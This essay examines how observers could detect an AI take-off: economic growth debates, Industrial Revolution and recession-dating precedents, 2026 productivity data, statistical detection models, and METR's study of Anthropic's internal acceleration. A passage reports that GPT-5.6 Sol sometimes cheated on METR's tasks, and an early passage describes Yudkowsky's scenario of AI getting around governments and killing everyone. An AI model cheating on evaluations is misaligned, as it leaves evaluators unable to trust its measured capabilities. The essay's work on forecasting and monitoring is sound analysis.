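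In the commenter's modern version of this history, US output doubles in 15 years and then in seven, and an observer accepts that something fundamental has changed only at the end of the second doubling. Kokotajlo thought that if a pandemic or crisis had come first, respectable economists could call the growth catch-up and noise until about the fifth of those seven years. Doubling in seven years takes growth of about 10% a year, and catch-up growth can be that fast. The US economy grew by roughly 9–13% a year from 1934 to 1936 as it recovered from the Depression.

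Eliezer Yudkowsky took a more extreme view. In an online debate about take-off speeds (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. He thought regulation held output back more than a lack of clever ideas did. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost nothing compared with the years of testing and approval. AI could design better houses, but builders would still need permission to build them. An AI would have to be powerful enough to get around governments before it could change output much, and by then it would be too late.

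Christiano thought it unlikely that the whole world would refuse to build better factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors. He also predicted that, before any jump in output, people could see companies like Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, steep rises in the price of whatever chip factories need, and total investment in the trillions. He estimated that spending on AI research was then about $10 billion a year.

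Ordinary growth can't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because Yudkowsky expected it right up to the end and Christiano expected it until the early stages of a take-off. Investment is a better test, and by 2026 there was a large investment boom, as Christiano had predicted. But a boom is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because companies can spend heavily on data centres without the rest of the economy becoming much more productive.

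In November 2026, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If it arrived that soon, world output would not have time to double over four years beforehand, so output would be hard to use as a warning. The criterion might still be met afterwards if the economy took years to respond, but that possibility is Kokotajlo's objection.

### What people noticed of the Industrial Revolution

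The largest known acceleration in output began in Britain in the late eighteenth century, when some of the best economists in history lived there.

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engine first went into commercial use. Smith knew that England produced much more than it had a century earlier, but he remarked that hardly five years had passed in that time without some book or pamphlet claiming to show that the country was in decline. He thought progress was often too gradual to notice over short periods, and that the troubles of a few trades or districts could make people suspect that the whole country was getting poorer. To judge a country's progress properly, he thought, people had to compare dates far apart. He also thought that a country could eventually reach the limit of the wealth that its land and situation allowed.

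Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply, so any gain in living standards would be temporary. The population of England and Wales roughly doubled between 1801 and 1851 without the collapse in living standards that his argument suggested.

In 1817, David Ricardo expected farmers to move on to worse and worse land until profits fell too low for further investment. He thought improvements in machinery could delay the decline in profits, and in 1821 he added a chapter on whether machinery harmed workers, but he didn't expect it to make growth continue indefinitely.

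A French diplomat wrote of an industrial revolution in 1799, and French writers used the term more often in the 1820s and 1830s. Friedrich Engels used it in 1845, but it became common in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures of 1880–81, published in 1884, about a century after the Industrial Revolution began.

Later historians had the opposite problem, because they knew how the story ended and at first made the acceleration too sharp. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the standard estimates of British growth in 1962. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley showed that these were too high, and they revised their own figures in 1992:

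| Yearly growth | Total output: Deane and Cole | Total output: Crafts and Harley | Output per person: Deane and Cole | Output per person: Crafts and Harley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1780–1801 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 1801–1831 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

Much of the correction concerned cotton. It grew far faster than farming, building and most other trades, and the earlier estimates had given it too much weight.

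On the revised figures, output per person rose by only about 9% in the 21 years after 1780, or less than half a per cent a year, which was slow enough for one bad harvest to hide. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo may therefore have overlooked the Industrial Revolution because there was little sign of it in the economy as a whole. Visitors to Manchester could see the cotton mills, but factories in one industry were not enough to show that growth would continue for two centuries.

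None of them had national accounts, which governments began to compile regularly only in the 1930s and 1940s. Britain held its first census in 1801. Modern economists would do better, but Crafts and Harley were still cutting estimates of growth by a third or more two hundred years later, so missing data was not the only reason for the delay.

### How long it takes to date a recession

Economists have much more practice at recognising recessions. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when each one began and ended. It defines a recession as a significant decline in activity across the economy that lasts more than a few months. It looks at monthly figures for income, employment, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, and at quarterly output. It has no fixed formula, and a short decline can count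 if it is deep enough. The committee dates the start of a recession to the peak of activity and the end to the trough.

The committee waits until it has no real doubt, so its announcements come late:

| Peak | Announced | Delay | Trough | Announced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 months | March 1991 | December 1992 | 21 months |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 months | November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 months |
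| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 months | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 months |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 months | April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 months |

The 2007 peak took three times as long to announce as the 2020 peak because activity declined gradually at first. In August 2008, eight months into the recession, the official estimate still showed output growing at an annual rate of 3.3% in the second quarter. In 2020, by contrast, the downturn was obvious without an official announcement, because 3.3 million Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefits in a single week in March, nearly five times the previous record.

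Large, abrupt breaks are therefore easier to recognise than gradual ones, though the troughs are a partial exception. The 2020 rebound was abrupt, but the committee took 15 months to date the trough, partly because it had to be sure that any new fall would count as a separate recession. The delay in recognising a change depends on what people have to rule out as well as on the size of the change.

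Even a quick announcement can come after a recession has ended. The committee announced the 2020 peak unusually quickly, but the recession had ended two months earlier. The 1990 recession was also over by the time the committee announced that it had begun, and the 2001 recession ended in the month its start was announced.

### How far the lesson applies to AI

A more dramatic take-off would be more dangerous, but it may not be easier to recognise in output statistics, because output rarely rises as abruptly as it falls. A government can close restaurants in a day, whereas a company needs months or years to build a factory. The fastest rise in recent US history, in the summer of 2020, happened because businesses reopened. An AI system could improve abruptly, but its effect on output would probably still begin gradually, and gradual changes are harder to recognise.

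Size is a further problem. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a forum post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else, and argues that even steady growth in the AI part would make little difference to the total until shortly before it took over. Suppose the AI part is 1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3%:

| Year | AI's share at the start | Growth of total output |
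|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 2 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 4% | 7% |
| 4 | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 13% | 15% |
| 6 | 22% | 24% |

The AI part doubles every year throughout these six years. Cotton also grew quickly from a small base. Someone who watched only total output would see two or three fairly normal years and then explosive growth. This helps explain why an economist could reasonably dismiss AI in the second year and be badly wrong by the sixth.

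The recession committee's members also know what recessions look like, because there have been dozens, and they agree on which figures matter. Nobody would have these advantages in a take-off, which no economist has seen. The acceleration in US productivity around 1995 is a closer precedent than a recession. Growth in output per hour rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3%, but many economists did not accept that the change was real until around the end of the decade, and some still doubted that it would last. How long a change must continue before it can be distinguished from noise is partly a statistical question, and detection theory gives a limit.

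### The US economy in 2026

US gross domestic product (GDP) grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a year. At 4.3%, output would double in about 16 years, whereas Christiano's criterion requires it to double in four.

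Less than a month earlier, the Bureau had estimated growth of 3.4% for the same quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment in AI and software. Growth was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth. With swings and revisions this large, an extra percentage point of growth from AI would be hard to detect in any one quarter.

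AI clearly affected investment. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4%. But these figures measure the building of data centres, which would have raised output while it lasted even if the AI had turned out to be useless.

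Even the boost to GDP from building depends on where the equipment comes from. Canadian purchases of computer equipment rose 28% in the first half of 2026, but 75% of the equipment was imported. Statisticians count the purchases as investment and then subtract the imports, so $100 of spending adds only about $25 to Canadian GDP. Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP* (2026) cites economists at the Royal Bank of Canada who found no net effect on Canadian output so far.

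Any efficiency gains from AI would show up better in labour productivity, or output per hour of work. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, with output up 3.7% and hours worked up 0.1%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That figure came out before the Bureau raised its estimate of GDP, so it may rise too. Productivity grew by a more ordinary 2.1% over a full year.

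Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, 0.7 percentage points faster than the 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Statisticians had just revised their figure for the second quarter of 2026 by the same amount, from 1.4% to 2.1%. An average over several years is much more reliable than a figure for one quarter, so the improvement since 2019 is probably real. But it began about three years before ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to explain all of it.

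In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion. They found that AI's effect on productivity across the economy was small so far, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably came from causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Effects on jobs were small and mixed. They also found a sharp rise in data-centre investment and higher prices for inputs such as memory chips, much as Christiano had predicted, though on a smaller scale. They did most of the analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

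St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) notes that since generative AI arrived, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. An effect of AI should appear first in this sector because it includes software, but the timing alone doesn't prove that AI was the cause. Companies also now credit AI more often when they discuss productivity with investors, according to St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), though they have an incentive to sound enthusiastic.

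### Why the figures may lag

Many people use AI at work, but their employers haven't changed much. By May 2026 about half of US employees used it at work, up from 21% in 2023, according to Gallup figures in Dir.bg's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), a Bulgarian news article that also promotes an AI course. The same article describes an NBER survey of nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries. It found that 78% of their firms used AI, but the executives thought it had added only 0.2% to yearly productivity growth over three years. Carollo and colleagues found that most US firms used AI lightly or not at all.

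Joël Blit, an economist who spoke to Global News, thinks the larger gains come when firms reorganise around a technology. Barnes & Noble used the internet to keep track of its stock, while Amazon used it to change how people buy books. Firms first have to retrain people and redesign their work, as they did when factories were electrified. This can lower measured productivity for a while, because firms pay for the hours spent reorganising but statisticians don't count most of the result as output.

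Because of these delays, AI could already be useful without showing up in aggregate statistics. But the delays can also be used to explain away any disappointing figure, so anyone who expects a boom should say how many years of slow productivity growth would count as evidence against it.

Statisticians also have trouble measuring improvements in quality. If a company replaces its chatbot with a much better one at the same price, measured output rises only if statisticians adjust for the improvement. Even perfect adjustments would not make GDP a good measure of what AI can do. Suppose people always buy goods in the same proportions, and AI makes half of their usual purchases 10 times cheaper. The whole basket then costs 55% as much as before, so the same resources can produce 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, they can produce twice as much. The second AI is a thousand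 times better at its half of the economy, but output is only about 10% higher than with the first.

Faster AI research, the acceleration that forecasters worry about most, would be especially hard to find in GDP. National accounts mostly value a company's in-house research at what the company spends on it. If AI doubled the speed of research at Anthropic while the company's spending stayed the same, measured output would barely change until Anthropic sold the results.

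## A statistical limit on detecting an intelligence explosion

Someone who could watch AI research directly wouldn't have to wait for output statistics, but they would still have to decide whether a run of quick improvements was a real acceleration or just luck. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long this takes an observer with nearly perfect information. In its examples, the observer needs between 40% and 99% of the time before the explosion to decide, depending on how large each improvement is. The examples illustrate the paper's theorems, and the paper states that they are not forecasts of AI development.

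### Improvements that arrive at random

Li and colleagues take their growth equation from Chan and colleagues, along with the value of 1.39 for r, the returns to research. They replace the equation's smooth curve, which has a single explosion date, with separate improvements that arrive at random intervals. Each improvement multiplies software quality by the same factor, and better software shortens the average wait for the next one. Each time quality doubles, improvements arrive 1.31 times as often (2^ε, where ε is 0.39).

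The waits vary a lot. If the average is 4.5 months, about 20% of waits last less than one month and 14% last more than nine. This doesn't affect whether an explosion happens in the model, which is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. But it does spread out the date:

| Size of each improvement | Average wait at the start | Average time to explosion | 90% range | Chance within a year |
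|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | Practically none |
| 10% | 19 days | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 15 months | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

In every row, software initially improves at the same average pace. When each improvement is 1%, a doubling takes about 70 of them, so the long and short waits mostly cancel. When each improvement is a doubling, the first few waits are the longest and make up much of the total, so one slow improvement at the start can delay the explosion by months. The date is also less predictable when improvements vary in size than when they are all equal, even if the average time to explosion is the same.

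These results assume an exact value of r. Because r is uncertain, Li and colleagues also tried a range of values based on a published estimate, which gave a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to explosion is about 17 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. Although an explosion is certain whenever r is above 1, the average wait is infinite because values barely above 1 lead to such long waits.

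The model also leaves out Ord's generation time. When Li and colleagues add a fixed delay of three months to the smooth version, quality never becomes infinite, but the total number of doublings eventually doubles about every six months. The "explosion date" is therefore best read as roughly when progress becomes extremely fast.

### Why the end doesn't become easier to predict

Forecasts improve in absolute terms as the explosion gets closer, but the uncertainty stays the same size relative to the time left. This is because the process after each improvement is the same as it was at the start, only faster.

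If each improvement is a doubling, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is about 10 to 32 months when the expected doubling time is 4.5 months, and two to seven weeks when it is a week. Having watched the whole process up to that point doesn't narrow the range, because the uncertainty is about how long future improvements will take.

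This matters for anyone whose response takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion. It has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example, a doubling already takes only 4.5 months at the outset, so the government would have to begin before AI had fully taken over the research.

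A company could gain time by moving some of its automated researchers to other work, such as safety. In the smooth version of the model, permanently moving half of them makes the explosion take about 2.6 times as long but doesn't prevent it. To prevent it, the company would have to keep raising the share it moved, to 47% once software was ten times as good as at the start and 85% once it was a thousand times as good. Li and colleagues point out that even then, safety research might not keep up.

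### How many improvements it takes to be sure

For the detection problem, Li and colleagues compare two possibilities. In one, improvements keep arriving at a constant average rate, so software grows at a steady percentage rate. In the other, each improvement makes the next arrive sooner. An observer records the waits and then decides once which possibility is true. The number of improvements needed is approximately:

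n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

- n is the number of improvements the observer has to see before deciding.
- ℓ is the acceleration per improvement, or how much the natural logarithm of the arrival rate rises each time. If each improvement raises quality by a fraction h, then ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h).
- z depends on how often the observer may be wrong. For a 5% chance of mistaking steady growth for acceleration, and a 5% chance of the reverse mistake, z is 1.645.

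The formula has this shape because the first few waits provide almost no evidence. The expected wait is nearly the same under both possibilities at first, and the difference grows with each improvement. The evidence from one wait grows with the square of that difference, so the total evidence grows with the cube of the number of improvements, and observing twice as many improvements gives about eight times the evidence.

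For doubling-sized improvements, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 2, or 0.27. The first factor in the formula is 3.19 and the second is 2.39, so n is about 7.6. The formula is accurate only when ℓ is small, and the exact answer is 9:

| Size of each improvement | Number needed: formula | Number needed: exact | Average time to a decision | Average time to explosion | Improvements then arrive, compared with the start |
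|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 130 | 6.6 months | 16.7 months | 1.7 times as often |
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 11.4 months | 17.0 months | 3 times as often |
| 100% | 8 | 9 | 17.3 months | 19.0 months | 11 times as often |
| Tenfold | 3 | 5 | 24.9 months | 25.2 months | 90 times as often |

With 1% improvements, the observer has about ten months left after deciding. With doublings, the observer has 1.7 months left on average (90% range: 0.85 to 2.8 months). By then, software is 512 times as good as at the start. With tenfold improvements, the observer has about a week left.

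Smaller improvements make acceleration faster to detect because they come more often. If they are an eighth of the size, the observer needs about four times as many but sees eight times as many a month, so detection takes roughly half as long. The speed of detection depends on how irregular the underlying progress is, not on how often a company announces it. If software improved in 1% steps but outsiders saw only each completed doubling, they could still detect the acceleration after about two doublings, because each would take a fairly predictable time.

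Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research. Companies find many small savings, and occasionally something like the transformer makes a large difference at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in the data. It is also unclear what to count. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, then withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. The ideas that make an AI better will be even harder to count than finished results in mathematics.

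### What a real observer lacks

The observer in this test has the big advantage of knowing the original rate of improvement, the exact acceleration to look for and when it would have started.

If the original rate is unknown, the observer has to estimate it from the same waits. Li and colleagues expect this to require about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved it. With that many, the observer in their model decides after roughly 9 of 17 months for 1% improvements, 14 of 17 for 10% and 18.6 of 19 for doublings. If the size of the acceleration is also unknown, no test with a fixed number of improvements can guarantee a low error rate, because the acceleration might be too slight to show up. The observer therefore has to choose the smallest acceleration worth detecting.

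An unknown starting date causes a different problem. *Change Point Detection and Mean-Field Dynamics of Variable Productivity Hawkes Processes* (2025) examines events that trigger further events, as earthquakes trigger aftershocks. Once each event triggers more than one other on average, the effects of earlier events grow instead of fading. Early growth also looks almost like a straight line, so it can be hard to tell when the change began, even with plenty of later data.

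Prior knowledge helps only a little. If an observer already thinks acceleration is three times as likely as steady growth, the data must favour acceleration by about 6 to 1 to reach 95% confidence, compared with 19 to 1 when starting from even odds. But because evidence accumulates with the cube of the number of improvements, the observer typically needs only about 14% fewer improvements.

Accepting more mistakes helps somewhat more. With a 20% error rate instead of 5%, the formula gives about a third fewer improvements. For doublings, that means deciding after roughly 15 months instead of 17. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the decision. A government might accept a one-in-five chance of being wrong when demanding more data from companies, but not when shutting them down.

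A real monitor would also check continually instead of deciding once. It could then stop early if the evidence was clear, but each check would add another chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Repeated checks of a growing record share data, so the true figure would be lower, but each check would still need a stricter threshold than a single test. Li and colleagues leave open how to design the best alarm of this kind. Their figures don't rule out an earlier warning from continuous testing or from other evidence, such as a company's own experiments on how much AI helps its researchers.

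### Crossing the threshold without a visible take-off

In the cases so far, acceleration was strong from the start and only noise made it hard to detect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that people could miss the start of self-amplifying progress even without noise.

He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. For AI research, the number is:

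R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if none of the benefit were lost in testing, training and deployment. χ is the fraction of the benefit that remains after those steps, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes it to find the next one. If an improvement could raise productivity by 3%, 80% of that gain remains, and the next improvement becomes 2% harder to find, then R is 0.8 × 3 / 2 = 1.2. If R is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. This condition is closely related to the one Cunningham and colleagues use for a self-sustaining loop.

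Burtsev simulated five cases on a scale from today's AI, at 0, to the limit of the current research approach, at 1. He placed AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8, and set the pace so that without any feedback from AI, AGI would arrive in 24 years. That matches the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050. The cases differ only in a:

| Scenario | a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
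|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above the threshold | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient take-off | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

(The highest values of R follow from his equations.) He chose these values of a to show different kinds of behaviour, and no data yet support one over another, so the dates mean little in themselves.

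The third case is the most useful for judging whether a take-off can be recognised. R starts at 0.75, rises above 1 when AI is about 11% of the way to the limit, and falls below 1 again at about 30%, well before AGI. It stays above 1 for nearly five years, but according to the model's equations, the pace of progress rises by less than 2% in that time. This is because AI's help only just makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Without this feedback, the pace would have fallen to a quarter of its starting value by the time AGI arrived. Someone plotting capability against time would see an almost straight line from today to AGI, so no benchmark could reliably pick out the years in which R was above 1.

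This happens because nothing changes abruptly when R passes 1. Just above 1, small improvements amplify very slowly, at a rate that depends on how far R exceeds 1 and how long a development cycle takes. If R rises well above 1, the acceleration becomes obvious. An observer would then see it late, but perhaps not too late, since in the transient take-off AGI still precedes ASI by 2.7 years.

Fast progress doesn't prove that R is above 1, either. If a company doubles its research effort, progress in the model is about twice as fast, but R stays the same. Even in the smooth-scaling case, where R never exceeds 0.2, ASI arrives 22 years earlier than it would with no feedback. To tell whether R is above 1, people would have to measure how much AI helps research, how much of that help reaches the next AI model, and how quickly research gets harder.

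They would also have to look beyond one company. Suppose three companies each have an internal R of 0.6, and each gains 0.3 from each of the other two through published research, shared tools and staff who change jobs. R for the whole group is then 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2, so progress amplifies itself across the industry, even though each company would find an R below the threshold if it measured only its own loop. In Burtsev's simulations, an open network of this kind went from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for more secretive companies that put in more effort.

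Epidemics show a further reason for delay. A disease can become able to cause a major outbreak long before it does so, because each introduction may die out by chance. Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016) model this delay in *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*. In the simplest models, if each case infects 1.1 others on average, about nine in ten introductions from a single case still die out. AI research is unlikely to die out in this way, because it has many improvements under way at once. But a single new technique that could start an acceleration might still not be developed further, for example because the team that found it lost its funding.

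### What better data could change

The obvious remedy is to measure the feedback loop itself instead of its results. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, does something similar for simulated events and an epidemic, testing whether each event triggers more than one other on average. In a simulation where the true average was 1.10, he estimated it at three points from how fast events were accumulating, and got 1.41, 1.21 and 1.32. When the true average was 1.40, the estimates were 1.37, 1.38 and 1.40. The growth rate is therefore least reliable near the threshold of one, where people would most want to use it.

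He gets better results by estimating which event triggered which. For the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea, this method shows in hindsight that spread in hospitals had collapsed by 28 May, about two weeks before the usual indicator fell below 1. But someone using it during the outbreak could have established the collapse only a few days before the usual indicator did.

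An AI company could keep similar records of which earlier improvements made each new one possible. These records would also help separate AI's contribution from that of new staff and computing power, which resemble infections arriving from abroad. In simulations where only outside arrivals surged, Sornette's method falsely detected self-amplification in under 1% of cases. But infections are easier to define than improvements, and Sornette already knew roughly how long an infected person takes to infect others. A wrong value for that interval could make outside arrivals look like self-amplification.

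A model's assumptions can also hide a real change. Many researchers fit such data with models that rule out an explosion in advance, by assuming that each event triggers no more than one other on average. When Sornette fitted one of these models to simulated records containing a period with a true average of 1.35, the typical estimate was 0.96. An analyst relying on that estimate would have wrongly concluded that the system was just below the threshold.

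The choice of scale causes a similar problem. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate. The ratings are logarithms of a player's odds of winning, so the odds against a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Neither scale is wrong, but the same progress looks steady on a chart of ratings and accelerating on a chart of odds. The test by Li and colleagues avoids this problem only because its observer knows how large each improvement is.

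Nobody can tell from an acceleration alone how far progress will go. Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of accelerating world population growth, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The acceleration was real, but the percentage growth rate peaked within about a decade of their paper and has been falling since.

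## Measuring acceleration from 2024 to 2026: public benchmarks and Anthropic's internal data

AI progress appears to have sped up twice between 2024 and 2026. The first speed-up shows in public benchmark scores from about spring 2024, and the second in Anthropic's models from late 2025. Researchers needed roughly a year of data to notice either one, and about two years to make a good case for the first. Anthropic has not released most of the best evidence for the second.

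### The speed-up of 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 and estimated that growth in the best score on its index, the ECI, sped up in April 2024. The best score had since risen by about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year.

To find a break like this, an analyst can compare a straight line with one that bends at some date τ. Up to τ the two have the same form, a + b × t. After τ, the bent line has an extra term:

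score = a + b × t + c × (t − τ)

Here b is the old yearly growth and c is the growth added at the bend. A computer tries many dates for τ and keeps the one that leaves the smallest errors. The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because c can be zero, so the analyst has to penalise it for its two extra parameters, c and τ. A common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion:

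BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln n

n is the number of AI models, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of parameters. The line with the lower BIC wins. With 10 models, the bend has to cut the squared errors by 37% to win, and with 40 models by 17%.

The benchmark score can't reliably show an acceleration soon after it begins. At Epoch AI's growth rates, the score is less than 2 points above the old trend line after three months and 3.5 points above it after six. One unusually good model could be that far above the line by luck. After a year the gap is 7 points, which is harder to attribute to luck.

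Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration more strictly. It compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date and measured how well it predicted the next six months. They then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process. A curve that fits the past only because it is flexible predicts poorly. They also repeated the analysis with a score filled in for every day, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

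Progress had sped up on three of the four measures tested: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another to all other models. The reasoning models had started higher and were improving two to three times as fast. But on each measure, several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well. Two years after the break, it was still unclear from the data whether progress had sped up once to a new steady rate or was continuing to accelerate.

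The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on training for those conditions. However, the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

The date of the break is also less certain than "April 2024" suggests. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, in September of that year. The dates may differ because the kind of line used above can bend but not jump. If scores jumped in September, the best-fitting line would bend upward some months earlier.

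METR had already noted in its first report on time horizons, in March 2025, that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024. But only six data points supported this, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post. The post puts the growth of time horizons on METR's revised test at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old doubling time of seven months. The writer still expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computing budgets.

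### Where time horizons stop working

If a model succeeds at most of METR's longest tasks, its 50% time horizon is longer than any task METR has, so the estimate depends on the curve the researchers assume for its success rate. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The longest tasks also have the least reliable estimates of how long people take to complete them. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, the upper end of the error range for the time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals nearly five months of progress.

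Cheating also makes the time horizon uncertain. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes cheated on the tasks. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at the same doubling time. Longer tasks wouldn't fix this, because the uncertainty is about what should count as success.

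The best-known public measure was reaching its limit in the spring of 2026, about six months into the second speed-up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also looked at Anthropic's revenue, which had tripled in the first quarter, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. Some of this growth came from taking market share, which Anthropic can't keep doing once it has most of the market. Todd thought the next three to six months of revenue would help show whether AI as a whole was speeding up.

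### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's staff investigated from inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published their report on 5 November. According to the long extracts Mowshowitz quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic progress, computing budgets, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

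The main quantitative result uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

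METR's overall estimate is a twofold acceleration in October 2026 relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, for well-specified tasks only. The estimate's range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the confidence interval because it also includes uncertainty about whether the index measures the right thing.

METR could not observe AI's contribution directly, so it looked at the other possible causes. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible. Staff interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration but considered this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

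That 80% implies a different speed-up from AI alone depending on whether the causes add or multiply. If they add, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so the speed-up is 1.8. If they multiply, it is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used when they revised their forecasts.

The 80% applies only to October 2026. METR thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. The 1.9 is an average over the whole period, so it includes months when AI probably contributed much less.

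METR's researchers had not expected this result. In their text, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, they explain that a clear acceleration would be surprising because of diminishing returns and the dependence on growing computing power. Most of the project staff changed their minds after seeing the data, though they still disagreed with one another.

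Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public and removed it. METR could state its conclusions freely and reveal that they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The redacted evidence was not decisive, since much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

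Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is a real problem for anyone who wants more disclosure, because the most convincing evidence of an acceleration may also be the most useful to people who want to copy it. But it applies much less to publishing a simple figure for the speed-up than to explaining its causes.

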